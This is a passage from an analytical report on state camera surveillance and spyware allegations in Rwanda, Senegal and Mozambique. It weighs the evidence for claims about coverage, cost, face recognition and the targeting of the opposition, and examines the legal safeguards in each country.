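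Sources name different suppliers for the cameras. According to a promotional feature in The New Times, AOS Ltd, an affiliate of the South Korean telephone company Korea Telecom, installed cameras in several parts of Kigali in partnership with the police. These may be the cameras in RISA's plan or a separate batch. Unwanted Witness names Huawei as the government's partner, which fits Nyabiage's report of Chinese equipment in all 11 countries. Both accounts could be right, since AOS could have installed Chinese cameras. Tech Digest also lists South Korea among the other countries whose companies supplied the 11 governments, possibly because of AOS.

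### What 55% of Kigali could mean

Unwanted Witness (2025) alleges that Rwanda used smart city projects to "cover 55% of Kigali with CCTV networks", according to Kisakye's summary of a report on spyware and surveillance that the group launched in Harare on 10 June 2025. Kisakye does not explain in the summary what the percentage measures.

It also isn't clear where the number first appeared. Musoke (2025), in *Targeted, tracked, and silenced*, says the group used desk research and interviews, so the 55% probably came from an earlier publication or an interviewee rather than a count of cameras.

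Kigali covers 730 square kilometres and had 1.86 million people in 2024, according to the City of Kigali's *City Development Strategy*. It is divided into 161 small administrative areas called cells.

| What the 55% might measure | What it would mean | How likely it is |
|---|---|---|
| Land area | Cameras watch about 400 km² | Very unlikely, as it would take about 13,000 cameras |
| Residents | About 1 million people live near a camera | Possible, depending on what counts as near |
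| Cells | 89 of the 161 cells have a camera | Possible, but one camera would be enough for a cell to count |
| Main roads or junctions | Cameras watch just over half of them | Possible, and it fits where officials said the cameras would go |
| Progress in installation | Workers had put up 55% of the planned cameras | Possible, and it would mean 192 cameras under the 2018 plan |

The estimate of 13,000 cameras is low because it assumes that each one has a clear view for 100 metres in every direction, with no buildings or hills in the way and no overlap between cameras. Even 13,000 is more than a third of all the cameras that the IDS researchers counted in ten countries. On the same assumptions, the 349 cameras in the 2018 plan would cover about 1.5% of Kigali's land.

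The 55% in the last row of the table may be the share of planned cameras installed, rather than the share of Kigali that the police can see. In 2022 Unwanted Witness apparently used "coverage" in this way when it gave "83% coverage" for the second phase of Uganda's network.

Kisakye's summary also seems to confuse Kampala's cameras with Nairobi's, so it may contain other mistakes. The 55% figure is unreliable without a definition.

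Global Voices describes cameras throughout Kigali's neighbourhoods. Rwanda Today described a smaller network on main roads, so the system may have grown between the two reports.

### Speed cameras, plate readers and big events

Rwandan police put up their first speed camera at Kanzenze, in Bugesera district, in July 2019, and have since installed hundreds more on Kigali's streets and on highways around the country, according to the Rwanda National Police's *How speed enforcement cameras work*.

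The cameras measure speed with lidar, which times how long pulses of laser light take to bounce back from a vehicle. Each time gives the vehicle's distance, and the change in distance between pulses gives its speed. Police say the cameras can tell apart two vehicles driving side by side and can measure traffic in both directions. They allow drivers 10% above the posted limit, so a camera in a 60 km/h zone is set to 66.

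Police later added cameras to penalise drivers who run a red light or cross a junction in the wrong lane, according to another report in The New Times. Uganda suspended its automatic fines after about a week of public anger, while Rwanda expanded from five pilot sites to hundreds of cameras. Either Rwandan drivers complained less or their complaints had less effect.

Police also need a vehicle's plate number to fine its driver automatically. Munyuza said that some of the cameras read plates and send them in real time to the command post at police headquarters. Speed enforcement also covers the highways from Kigali towards Uganda, Tanzania, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo. If the highway cameras read every plate and police keep the readings, police could look up when a critic's car left the capital and which border it was heading for. The cameras would be far less useful for this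 if they kept only the plates of speeding drivers.

How much camera data police keep therefore matters. John Bosco Kabera, the police spokesman at the time, told Rwanda Today that internal procedures govern its storage. Police also said that the data travels over a private network that nobody can reach from the public internet. This gives some protection against hackers but does not stop an officer with a login from searching for a journalist's car.

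There is less evidence that the cameras help to solve crimes. Sebera and the police spokesman Theos Badege praised them in 2018, before RISA had bought them. Badege mainly argued that they would save money, saying police could "achieve more with fewer resources".

The cameras are also useful for policing large events. In September 2025 Kigali hosted the road cycling world championships, which brought foreign teams and big crowds to the city's main roads. Police probably followed the races on the cameras already installed along those roads. An officer can use them to spot a crowd spilling onto the course, or to clear a route for an ambulance, without identifying anybody. The same cameras would also give police a good view of a protest march.

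### Face recognition and identity records

When Munyuza described the network, he mentioned speeding, other traffic offences and number plates, but not faces. Rwanda's inclusion in the IDS report doesn't show that Kigali has face recognition either. According to Biometric Update, the report covered systems that recognise faces or number plates, so the plate readers would be enough for Rwanda to be included.

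The government has the photographs it would need to identify people from footage, because national identity cards carry them. It also plans to introduce a single digital identity by 2029, according to the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *ICT Sector Strategic Plan* (2025). The plan presents this as a way to improve public services and build an economy based on data, but a single up-to-date register is also easier for police to search.

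Rwanda uses AI to manage identity at its borders, according to a 2025 study by CIPESA. A border check normally compares one traveller, standing still in good light, with one document, which is much easier than identifying a stranger in a crowd. The border system is therefore weak evidence of what the street cameras can do, and it does not show that police have connected them to the identity register.

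### The 3,500 telephone numbers

The Unwanted Witness report combines its claim about the cameras with a separate allegation that Rwanda worked with NSO Group to target more than 3,500 phone numbers, including those of dissidents and exiled journalists. NSO Group is the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

The 3,500 figure dates from July 2021. Forbidden Stories, a journalism organisation in Paris, and Amnesty International had obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they investigated with a group of newspapers. They concluded that NSO's government customers had selected these as the numbers of people of interest, and attributed more than 3,500 of the numbers to Rwanda.

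A number on the list doesn't prove that the phone was infected. The customer may have selected the number without attacking it, or the attack may have failed, for example because the phone had been updated. To confirm an infection, specialists have to search the phone itself for traces of the spyware. Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. It found infections on 23 and signs of an attempt on 14, while the results for the other 30 were inconclusive. Those phones came from several countries and were not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 3,500 phones Rwanda infected. NSO denied that the list was a list of Pegasus targets.

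The strongest evidence comes from Carine Kanimba's phone. Her father, Paul Rusesabagina, is the former hotel manager whose story inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda*. He became an opponent of the government and was detained in Kigali in 2020 after being tricked into boarding a plane in Dubai. The journalist Michela Wrong recounts that somebody repeatedly attacked Kanimba's phone with Pegasus while she campaigned for his release. The attacks began in January 2021 or earlier.

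Rwanda is the likely customer, but this is an inference, because the traces on a phone do not show who the customer was. NSO says it sells only to governments, and it is hard to think of another government with as much reason to follow Kanimba's campaign.

The claim about South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, is much weaker. The newspapers reported in 2021 only that Rwanda appeared to have selected his number in 2019. Kisakye, summarizing the Unwanted Witness report, writes that Pegasus infected his phone during more recent tension over the war in eastern Congo, but no published examination of the phone supports this.

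Rwanda denies all of this. In July 2021 its foreign minister, Vincent Biruta, said that the country did not use Pegasus and did not have the technical capability. Human Rights Watch also cites a Financial Times investigation into NSO's software from October 2019. President Paul Kagame had responded the month after it was published that such software was too expensive and that Rwanda relied on human sources. The denials are hard to reconcile with the evidence from Kanimba's phone, but they are consistent with Rwanda's heavy use of informers.

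### Have the cameras been used against a critic?

Wakabi named Uganda, Zimbabwe and Mozambique, but not Rwanda, when he gave CIVICUS examples of governments using these systems against dissent. The well-known cases against Rwandan critics don't depend on footage from Kigali's streets either.

Some of those cases happened in other countries. Patrick Karegeya, a former intelligence chief who had turned against Kagame, was found dead in a Johannesburg hotel room on 1 January 2014. According to Human Rights Watch, South African investigators linked his murder directly to the Rwandan government. Kagame denies involvement. Spyware can be used against exiles abroad, who are out of range of the cameras at Kigali's junctions.

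Prosecutors in Rwanda have relied on private chat messages in court, according to Global Voices. On 19 June 2025, authorities arrested Victoire Ingabire, the leader of an unregistered opposition party, at her home in Kigali. She lived openly in the city, so they had little need of cameras to find her. The arrest was connected with a trial of members of her party that was already under way, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Rwanda* (2026).

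According to the same Human Rights Watch report, few journalists, activists or opposition members dare to criticise the government in public. This may be the main reason Rwanda has nothing like the Ugandan police statement of November 2020. Kigali hasn't had protests on the scale of Kampala's or Nairobi's, so the absence of a case is weak evidence that police would hold back if people marched. Cameras may add to the fear that keeps people at home, but their effect would be hard to separate from the fear of informers, arrest or worse.

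John Williams Ntwali, a journalist who reported critically on the government, died in Kigali in January 2023. Police said a car had hit the motorcycle taxi he was riding. Rights groups asked for an independent investigation and complained that the authorities had published no photographs or video of the crash. There may have been no camera at the spot, but if there was one, the police controlled the recording, as in the case of Rita Nabukenya in Uganda.

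### What the law allows

Rwanda had no general data protection law when the cameras went up. Police said a law on information and communication technologies protected the recordings. The British rights group Article 19 had found that this law gave regulators sweeping powers of search and surveillance without judicial or independent oversight, according to Rwanda Today. Article 23 of the constitution protects privacy, but experts told the newspaper that the government had yet to put the right into practice.

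The law on personal data and privacy followed in October 2021. It applies to public bodies as well as companies and treats biometric information as sensitive, which should put face recognition systems under stricter rules than ordinary cameras. However, public bodies can process personal data without consent when they need it for their official duties, which include policing. The National Cyber Security Authority, a government body, enforces the law, so a driver who thinks police misused a plate record would have to complain to one state body about another.

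Rwanda's 2013 interception law lets the security services listen to calls and read messages with a warrant from a prosecutor rather than a judge. In urgent cases the prosecutor can give permission verbally and put it in writing within 24 hours. Telephone companies must make their networks capable of interception. As with Uganda's vehicle trackers, the warrant requirement probably doesn't cover camera footage.

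According to ADF, the IDS researchers found that none of the 11 countries gives people a proper way to seek redress for smart surveillance errors. CIPESA's *Rwanda Universal Periodic Review*, a submission on the country's human rights record, argues that freedom of expression in Rwanda has declined as surveillance has increased.

### The government's case

The government responds that the cameras help keep Kigali safe and orderly. Some politicians support this view. Théobald Mporanyi, an MP on the budget committee, said in 2018 that thieves were finding new methods as the country developed and that police had to keep up.

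It is a reasonable argument for having some cameras, but Kigali's low crime rate doesn't show that they work, because Sebera said before the purchase that Kigali was "already a safe city". According to the AOS feature, a strong camera network reduces crime by up to 51%, but the figure isn't tied to Kigali. Researchers have reported the same figure for cameras in car parks, mostly in Britain, so it may have come from that research.

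RISA's plan would have made it fairly easy to test properly whether the cameras reduced crime. It covered about 100 sites, each with a known installation date, so police could have compared the change in crime at those junctions with the change at similar junctions without cameras.

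## Senegal: the national safe city programme

Senegal's police have nearly 500 street cameras in 13 cities. Huawei supplied the cameras under a government programme called Smart Senegal. Police reportedly used them to find protesters during the unrest of 2021 to 2024, when police arrested about 2,000 members of the main opposition party, Pastef. Pastef won the presidency in March 2024, and its government has since borrowed money to expand the network.

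### From government offices to street cameras

Senegal and China resumed diplomatic relations in October 2005 after a break of about ten years, and Huawei's first large government project followed in 2006. *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar* (Niang, 2025) describes how Huawei first connected 53 government sites to a fast network for voice, video and data, then laid fibre-optic cable to extend it.

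The government set up a computing agency, ADIE, now called Sénégal Numérique (SENUM), in 2004 to carry out its digital plans. SENUM owns fibre and radio masts that the police use, but the interior ministry runs the cameras through its national video surveillance centre.

Safe City is one of five parts of Smart Senegal. The others are an undersea internet cable, public Wi-Fi, equipment for schools and universities, and offices that offer several public services in one place. Installation of the cameras probably started between 2016 and 2021. Niang doesn't give a date, but the broadband project that came before the cameras began in January 2016, and some cameras were working by 2021 if police used them against protesters that year.

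### What the $85 million loan paid for

China Eximbank lent Senegal $85 million for the national broadband project, which extended the government's network and built a data centre in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. Niang lists this separately from Safe City, and the $85 million is not the cost of the cameras. The cameras may send their pictures over the network's fibre, so the loan could have made them cheaper to install.

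| Project | What the money was for | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-gov 1, 2006 | Network linking 53 government sites | $49.6 million | China |
| E-gov 2 | 3,000 km of fibre | about $50 million | China |
| National broadband, from 2016 | Larger government network and a data centre | $85 million | China Eximbank |
| Safe City | Nearly 500 cameras, command centres and 625 communication devices | not known | probably China Eximbank |
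| Dakar camera extension, 2024 | More cameras and 26 police operations sites | 30 billion CFA francs (about $48 million) | West African Development Bank |
| Security forces' communications, 2025 | Police radio and cameras in Dakar, Diamniadio and Saly | 40 billion CFA francs (about $70 million) | West African Development Bank |

Eximbank probably paid for the first cameras too, because Niang describes Huawei's state contracts in general as part of the bank's loans. If so, Smart Senegal should have a separate loan agreement, which would give a better idea of the price.

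IPS ranks Kenya third among the 11 countries, at $219 million, so any figure the IDS researchers found for Senegal must be lower. Senegal may instead be one of the two countries for which they found no spending figure.

### How large the first network is

Senegal's national network is small, with far fewer cameras than greater Kampala alone. An even split would give each of the 13 cities about 38 cameras. Dakar probably has far more than that, which would leave some towns with only a few.

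Niang's other numbers don't quite fit together. He counts 13 cities in six regions but lists 12 places in seven regions, and three of the 12 are pairs of neighbouring towns. He also counts five command centres but names only Dakar, Saly, Saint-Louis and Kaolack, though two of the five may be in Dakar. These minor discrepancies suggest that he combined figures from different dates or documents, so "nearly 500" is best taken as the network's approximate size before the recent expansion.

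### The arrests of 2021 to 2024

Riots broke out in March 2021 after police arrested Pastef's leader, Ousmane Sonko, whom a woman had accused of rape. There was more violence in June 2023, when a court acquitted him of rape but convicted him of "corrupting youth", and again in February 2024, when President Macky Sall postponed the election.

Niang writes that police used the Safe City system to arrest "many rioters" in these years, including some at the university where he teaches. He says the cameras work with face recognition software. He puts the number of arrested Pastef members at 2,000 but doesn't say how many the cameras helped to find.

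He may have good local knowledge, but he cites no police statement, court file or witness for any of this. No admission like the one the Ugandan police made in 2020 is known from Senegal.

He also gets a technical detail wrong, which makes his account less reliable. He says the cameras could "unmask" people who had covered their faces, thanks to "embedded ELTE technology". But eLTE is a private 4G radio network that carries calls and video between police devices, and it can't identify a masked face. Some face recognition programs can match the part of a face above a mask, with more errors, but that ability doesn't depend on eLTE.

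Police could have used the cameras to catch masked protesters in a simpler way, without face recognition. An officer can pick out a man in a mask and a red shirt, then go back through the recordings until he appears with his face uncovered, since he may have put the mask on only when he reached the protest. This takes patience and several cameras along his route. To the person arrested, it would seem that the cameras had identified him despite the mask.

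Police therefore quite likely used footage to find some protesters, but it is only a supposition that they used face recognition. Trials might have settled the matter, since defence lawyers could have asked how police identified their clients, but parliament passed an amnesty in March 2024 for offences connected with the protests, which ended many of the cases. The best remaining evidence is probably in police files, which a government led by Pastef now controls. That government has an interest in showing how its predecessor treated Pastef members, though publishing the files would also reveal what its own police can do.

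### The internet shutdowns

The authorities also cut off mobile internet during the unrest in 2023 and again in February 2024. These shutdowns work in nearly the opposite way to the cameras, though accounts of digital repression in Senegal mention them together.

The government shuts down the internet by ordering telephone companies to stop carrying mobile data. It does not have to identify anyone, and everyone in the area loses access, including government supporters and shopkeepers. The shutdowns are well documented because the public notices within minutes and outside groups can measure the loss of traffic. The use of the cameras is not well documented, since a camera search affects particular people, who may never learn of it.

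The police could also have used both at once. Safe City has its own secure radio system, so officers could keep communicating while protesters' phones had no data connection. However, a shutdown would have deprived police of the live videos that protesters post of themselves, which are often clearer than footage from pole-mounted cameras.

### Did Senegal face a terrorist threat?

IPS's account of the IDS research overstates how safe Senegal is. According to IPS, the researchers found smart city surveillance even in countries such as Senegal and Zambia "that have no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges".

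Jihadist groups attacked hotels and other places popular with foreigners in the capitals of Mali and Burkina Faso in 2015 and 2016, and a beach resort in Ivory Coast in March 2016. Dakar and Saly have similar hotels. Senegal had not had an attack on that scale, but its government could reasonably worry about one when planning security in 2016.

The threat has since moved closer to Senegal. On 1 July 2025, fighters from JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, attacked several towns in Mali, including Kayes, the main city in the west, and Diboli, on the Senegalese border.

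Senegalese and European officials treat terrorism as a danger. *Programme operationnel Conjoint*, an EU project document published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists it among the crimes that Senegal's internal security forces need help to fight, along with people smuggling and human trafficking. The programme it describes also pays for better surveillance of land and sea borders. It continues under the present government, whose interior minister chaired a review of it in July 2026, according to *The Joint Operational Programme*, a report by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

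The attacks in Mali are still a poor justification for the cameras, because they came after Senegal had bought the first ones. The places on Niang's list are also all in the western half of the country, and none is near the Malian border. Dakar is more than 500 km from Diboli. Cameras in the capital might help police respond to an attack on a hotel or trace the attackers' car afterwards, but they would not help stop fighters from crossing the border in the east.

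The official case for the newest cameras hardly depends on terrorism. Pyramide Environnemental Consultants' *Projet de renforcement des infrastructures proactives et prédictives* (2025) is a Dakar consultancy's assessment, made in May 2025, of the environmental and social effects of expanding the network for the Youth Olympic Games. It lists the plan's aims as dealing quickly with public safety incidents, fires and accidents, keeping order, and protecting economic development. The ministry wanted "zero" major incidents that could damage the country's image. Terrorism isn't among the stated aims, although a terrorist attack would count as a major incident.

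So the IDS researchers underestimated the threat, but their main objection, that it doesn't explain this spending, is mostly right. Ordinary crime explains the spending better. The same assessment mentions thefts, banditry and frequent cattle rustling in Diamniadio. These matter a good deal to residents, even if the researchers would not call them a serious crime challenge.

### What the new government kept and expanded

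Pastef came to power promising more national control over technology, under a policy Niang calls the "New Technological Deal". He asked whether it would reduce Senegal's dependence on Huawei. Huawei still supplies the police cameras, although the lender has changed.

The West African Development Bank (BOAD), which is owned by the region's governments rather than by China, approved a loan of 30 billion CFA francs in December 2024. The loan was to pay for more cameras in Dakar, an extension of the network to the surrounding towns and 26 new operations sites in police premises, 24 of them in ordinary police stations, according to SenePlus' *La BOAD alloue 30 milliards de FCFA au Senegal*. Officers in a suburb could then watch their own streets instead of relying on a distant command centre. The new government had been in office for eight months, so officials may have started preparing the project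 under Sall.

The bank expected the loan to raise the "crime prevention rate" in the Dakar region to 80% and to cover at least 70% of sensitive areas (BOAD, 2024). The first target is close to meaningless, because if it means preventing four crimes in five, measuring it would require a count of crimes that didn't happen. The second depends on who decides which areas are sensitive, and these might well include a university with a history of protest.

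A second project, for 40 billion CFA francs, followed in 2025. BOAD's *Strengthening the electronic communications capacities of the internal security forces* (2025) provides for "100% coverage" of Dakar, Diamniadio and Saly with a mobile communications network and video surveillance. This project seems to have paid for the Games equipment, since it covers the same three places and has nearly the same name as the project the police later described.

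The 100% figure must refer mainly to radio. The consultants' assessment gives 100 new camera sites. If each had the same 100-metre view as in the Kigali estimate, together they would cover about 3 square kilometres, whereas Saly alone has an area of 14 square kilometres.

### The Youth Olympic Games

Dakar hosted the Youth Olympics from 31 October to 13 November 2026, the first Olympic event in Africa. The Chinese state trading company CNTIC was the contractor for the security system, with Huawei as its technical partner.

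Pyramide Environnemental Consultants list the planned locations of the 100 camera sites. Each site is a pole with power and a network connection, and may carry several cameras.

| Place | Camera sites planned |
|---|---|
| Amadou Mahtar Mbow University | 22 |
| Olympic swimming pool | 17 |
| Iba Mar Diop stadium | 14 |
| Dakar Arena | 12 |
| Lamantin Beach hotel, Saly | 9 |
| Equestrian centre | 8 |
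| Abdoulaye Wade stadium | 7 |
| Exhibition centre | 6 |
| Azalaï hotel | 3 |
| Terrou-Bi hotel | 2 |

These sports venues, hotels and university campus fit the stated purpose, and nothing about them suggests that officials chose them to watch the opposition. But the equipment is permanent, so students at Amadou Mahtar Mbow University will still be under the cameras long after the athletes leave.

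Other parts of the plan may matter more for future protests. The plan included 3,500 handheld and vehicle devices, which officers can take to any march. At least some have high-resolution cameras, and there are about seven times as many devices as there were cameras in the original Safe City network. The plan also included 15 radio base stations, about 200 km of fibre and network equipment for 30 police stations. The police were to have their own data centre because their data is sensitive. This gives them more control over where recordings are stored, but the companies that maintain the equipment could still have access.

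The equipment list includes nothing that predicts crime and does not mention face recognition, although the project's full French title describes the infrastructure as "proactive and predictive". The cameras are listed as "intelligent video surveillance", a term that can cover anything from spotting an abandoned bag to recognising a face.

The assessment names CNTIC, rather than the interior ministry, as the project's owner. This may be a mistake, or it may mean that CNTIC, the contractor, commissioned the assessment of its own project. The consultants planned to consult residents, but they describe the public consultation as a consultation with institutions. If only institutions were consulted, residents of the monitored areas had little say.

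After the Games, *JOJ 2026* (Cissé, 2026) described the technology the police had used. Cameras covered all the competition venues and the athletes' and officials' accommodation. The police radio network reached Pointe-Sarène, down the coast from Saly, and police and gendarmes shared a call centre for the emergency number, 112. The police also used drones and anti-drone equipment. Cissé credits this technology, and the police commissioner in charge of it, with much of the Games' success.

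The article praises more than it evaluates, and it mentions no arrest or incident in which the cameras helped. The Games may have been peaceful because nobody tried to attack them. The police also had many officers on the ground. *JOJ Dakar 2026* (Diop, 2026) reported that they had announced 6,277 for the venues, along with a new operations room in Saly. They banned private drones around the venues from 29 October to 14 November, including those used by journalists (Diop, 2026). The ban probably made the airspace safer, but it also left the police with the only aerial pictures of how they handled the crowds.

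According to *JOJ Dakar 2026* (Dia, 2026), the operator of Dakar's express train planned its own surveillance with four drones and some thermal cameras. Thermal cameras show heat, so they can help find a fire or a person on the tracks at night, but they are nearly useless for recognising faces.

### The law and the regulator

Senegal passed a data protection law in January 2008, more than ten years before Uganda, Kenya or Rwanda. The law created a regulator, the Commission de protection des données personnelles (CDP). Anyone who wants to process biometric data, such as face images prepared for matching, normally needs the CDP's authorisation. For policing and state security, the government can instead approve a system by decree after asking the CDP for its opinion.

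In November 2026 the CDP refused to let the French supermarket chain Auchan use face-recognition cameras in a Dakar shop, according to Xalima's *Reconnaissance faciale dans les supermarchés* (2026). It rejected the project as submitted, so Auchan could presumably change the plan and apply again.

The CDP isn't known to have made a similar decision about the police cameras, and Niang wrote in October 2025 that there had been no public debate about their use against political opponents. For years, officials have discussed replacing the 2008 law. For now, people in Dakar have better protection from face recognition in a supermarket than on the street, even though the police can arrest them while a shop can only ask them to leave.

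## Mozambique: cameras in Maputo and the question of where they stand

In 2016 Mozambique's government began putting up 450 street cameras in Maputo, the capital, and the neighbouring city of Matola. Three years later, police officers there said the cameras didn't work. The IDS researchers' main claim about Mozambique, according to IPS, is that they found cameras "in locations where political opposition is concentrated". That claim fits the 450 cameras poorly and a later police project, which South Korea financed, somewhat better.

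### A purchase through the president's family

Two Mozambican newspapers revealed the programme in 2016. On 4 May, @Verdade reported that between 2012 and 2014, under President Armando Guebuza, the president's military office, the Casa Militar, had bought a system for intercepting communications. The Chinese company ZTE installed it. The government bought it through Msumbiji Investment Limited, a Guebuza family company whose chief executive was the president's son Mussumbuluku, according to the passage quoted in Global Voices' *The Government of Mozambique is "Spying on its Citizens"* (2016).

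The system cost about $140 million, of which 8%, or about $11 million, went on commissions. Global Voices' English translation mistranslates the 8% as "eighty percent", which would be $112 million, so the wrong figure may have spread among readers who don't know Portuguese.

In July, Canal de Moçambique reported that the government had begun installing the cameras. The government had again hired Msumbiji without seeking other offers, and Msumbiji subcontracted the work to ZTE, according to Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique, Where the Government Will Soon Have 450 New Security Cameras* (2016). Canal de Moçambique thought the national security exception in procurement law might allow this, but the exception didn't remove the conflict of interest in choosing former president Guebuza's son. Guebuza had left office 18 months earlier, and his successor, Filipe Nyusi, was in charge when the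 cameras went up.

Nhanale and Nhamirre, in *Surveillance as a mechanism of political control in Mozambique*, date the start of the ZTE project to 2014, which fits the end of the purchase period. Most of the cameras probably went up after 14 June 2016, when Folha de Maputo reported in a headline that Maputo and Matola were going to get video surveillance.

### Street cameras and intercepted messages

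Nhanale and Nhamirre describe the cameras and the interception system as parts of one project. The two systems had the same supplier and intermediary. The interception system collects calls and data from telephone networks, and @Verdade reported that its operators needed neither a judge's permission nor the telephone companies' agreement.

@Verdade listed text messages, emails, web browsing and chat applications such as WhatsApp among the things the system could capture. The list probably overstates what the system could read by the time the article appeared, because WhatsApp had finished encrypting its users' messages a month earlier. Equipment inside a telephone network could then show that somebody was using WhatsApp, but not what they wrote. Ordinary calls and text messages had no such protection.

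The $140 million is the reported price of the interception system, and it isn't clear whether that included the cameras. If it did, they were a small part of the total. Rwanda planned to pay about $17,000 a camera in Kigali, including poles and cables, and at that price 450 cameras would cost less than $8 million.

### What officials said

The cameras appeared on white metal poles with little public explanation. *Como fortalecer a segurança pública em Moçambique com o uso de câmera de vigilância* (Franze, Maloa and Maloa, 2022) collects what officials told the press. João Matlombe, Maputo's councillor for transport, said the cameras would reduce crime but that the city hadn't designed the project. The police spokesman, Orlando Mundamane, said it didn't belong to the police either. The interior minister, Basílio Monteiro, finally accepted that the project was the government's, but he didn't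 give its cost or name the companies involved.

Fighting crime was a believable reason for the cameras, since kidnappers had been seizing business people for ransom in Maputo since 2011. But if the cameras were for the police, the police spokesman should have been able to say so. His answer makes more sense if the Casa Militar, which bought the interception system, also controlled the cameras.

### Whether the cameras work

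Franze and his co-authors interviewed ten duty officers at police stations in Maputo and Matola between September and December 2019. One inspector said the cameras "não funcionam" (don't work) because of a conflict over whether the state or a private company should manage them. Another said they weren't operating but didn't know why. A third said working cameras would already have brought the kidnappings under control. Franze has a degree from Mozambique's police academy, and the article argues for more investment in cameras, so reports of a broken system supported its argument. But the officers spoke anonymously and had little reason to invent the failure.

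But these officers worked at ordinary stations, so they would know that their own stations received no pictures but might not know whether the Casa Militar or the intelligence service did. Their testimony is good evidence that the cameras weren't helping the police with everyday crime in 2019, and weaker evidence that nobody was watching.

One of the inspectors said the cameras could film by day and night, tilt up and down and record sound, at a resolution of up to 3 megapixels, and that the system kept recordings for 90 days. He didn't mention face recognition, and this resolution would make it difficult on a wide road. A 3-megapixel picture is roughly 2,000 pixels across, so if it shows 20 metres of an avenue, a face is only about 16 pixels wide. Recognition software generally needs several times that. The same camera might capture enough detail if it pointed at a doorway.

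No later count of working cameras is known. In January 2024, the Centre for Democracy and Human Rights (CDD), a Mozambican rights group, complained that kidnappers operated freely in Maputo, without bothering to disguise themselves, despite an expensive investment in cameras. CDD's *Estado moçambicano está a fazer pouco ou nada para combater os raptos* (2024) lists two kidnappings and two attempts within about two months. Kidnappers could have operated this freely because the cameras were still broken, or because the cameras worked but nobody used the footage. The attorney general had complained of infiltrators in the criminal investigation service, who could have prevented useful footage from being acted on.

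### Other cameras on the same streets

At least three other camera projects have involved Maputo, and reports sometimes run them together.

| Project | Money or supplier | Purpose | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 cameras in Maputo and Matola | ZTE, through Msumbiji | Fighting crime, according to officials | Not working in November 2019 |
| Maputo city traffic system | City was considering bids in August 2016 | Catching traffic offences | Apparently never built |
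| Greater Maputo traffic system | South Korea's aid agency, KOICA | Automatic traffic fines | Under installation in October 2023 |
| National police cameras and fingerprint system | $88.7 million loan from South Korea's Exim Bank | Public order, crime and traffic | Due for completion by the end of 2025 |

Under the KOICA project, the road transport institute planned to send fines to drivers' homes, according to *Maputo Inatro passa a emitir multas por violacao do codigo de estrada* (2023) from AIM, the state news agency.

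The loan from South Korea's Exim Bank matters more to the IDS claim. It was to pay for a new central operations room in Maputo and others in the northern province of Nampula, according to Club of Mozambique, an English-language news site. It would also pay for a system to store and search fingerprints for criminal investigations. The government planned to complete the work in four years, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

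### How the researchers reached their finding

IPS gives no map, camera count or method for the finding about opposition areas. The country studies drew on researchers' "contextual experience" of their own countries, according to the Institute of Development Studies. Wakabi told CIVICUS that the reported locations suggested "targeted rather than neutral surveillance". His conclusion is an inference from camera locations, the weakest of the four grades of evidence, and the published locations of the ZTE cameras don't strengthen it much.

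The government put the cameras in Maputo and Matola, two cities that its own party ran. If it had wanted to put them among its opponents, it would have started elsewhere. Frelimo, which has governed since independence in 1975, kept both cities in the municipal elections of 2013, while the Casa Militar was buying from ZTE. The opposition party MDM won Beira, Quelimane and Nampula, three of the country's largest cities. Renamo, the biggest opposition party, was strongest in the centre and north, where its leader was directing an armed revolt from the Gorongosa forests.

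Maputo and Matola turned against Frelimo after officials chose the camera sites. Renamo claimed to have won both cities in the disputed municipal elections of 2023. Comparing camera locations with recent politics may therefore show a much stronger link to opposition support than existed when the sites were chosen.

Kidnapping explains the choice of cities better. Franze and his colleagues cite police figures of 29 kidnappings in Maputo and eight in Matola in 2013. The total of 37 matches the national figure for that year in CDD's *Another Era of Promises and Little Action* (2025), so it seems that every recorded case happened in the two cities that got cameras. Of the interior minister's count of 205 kidnappings from 2011 to March 2025, 182 (89%) were in Maputo City or the surrounding province, which includes Matola.

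The inspector who blamed the management dispute listed six Maputo avenues with cameras, along with the highway to South Africa. Four of the six, 24 de Julho, 25 de Setembro, Eduardo Mondlane and Julius Nyerere, run mostly through KaMpfumo, the central district of offices, embassies and expensive flats, where fewer than one in ten of the city's residents live. Here too, traffic and wealth explain the camera sites better than population does, and the kidnappers targeted wealthy people.

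The choice of camera sites could still have a political purpose. Protesters march to the centre because ministries and party offices are there, so a government worried about protests would want cameras on the central avenues regardless of how nearby residents vote. Comparing camera sites with votes alone would not reveal this motive.

The South Korean project fits the researchers' claim better. Club of Mozambique lists Nampula, Angoche, Ilha de Moçambique and Malema among the places due to get operations rooms. Renamo won all four towns in the 2018 municipal elections, about three years before the project was due to start. But the list also includes Eráti, a district next to Cabo Delgado province, where Islamist insurgents have been fighting since 2017, so the government had an ordinary security reason to equip this part of the country. Nampula province is also one of the country's two most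 populous. If the researchers meant these sites, they included a South Korean-funded project in a study of Chinese surveillance.

### A better test of camera locations

Neighbourhoods that favour the opposition can end up with more cameras even when officials ignore politics. For example, officials might put 40 cameras in each of a city's four busy neighbourhoods and five in each of its four quiet ones, and the opposition might happen to do well in three of the busy neighbourhoods and one of the quiet ones.

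| Invented city | Opposition neighbourhoods | Government neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, 40 cameras each | 3 | 1 |
| Quiet, 5 cameras each | 1 | 3 |
| Total cameras | 125 | 55 |

Opposition neighbourhoods have more than twice as many cameras as other neighbourhoods because more of them are busy, not because anyone used election results to place the cameras. Comparing equally busy neighbourhoods shows this, since busy ones have 40 cameras each and quiet ones have five, whichever party they support.

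Real neighbourhoods differ in several ways at once, so a researcher would need to estimate how the number of cameras depends on votes, population, traffic and recorded crime together. A simple version is:

cameras = a + b × opposition vote + c × population + d × traffic + e × recorded crime

*b* should be clearly above zero if the researchers' claim is right. If it falls to about zero once the calculation includes the other three, ordinary policing is enough to explain the camera sites.

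Maputo has seven municipal districts and 63 neighbourhoods, according to the *Maputo African Cities Report 2025* (2026). Comparing the districts would be a useful first look, but seven are too few to estimate five quantities with any confidence. Comparing the 63 neighbourhoods would be much better, and adding Matola's would help too.

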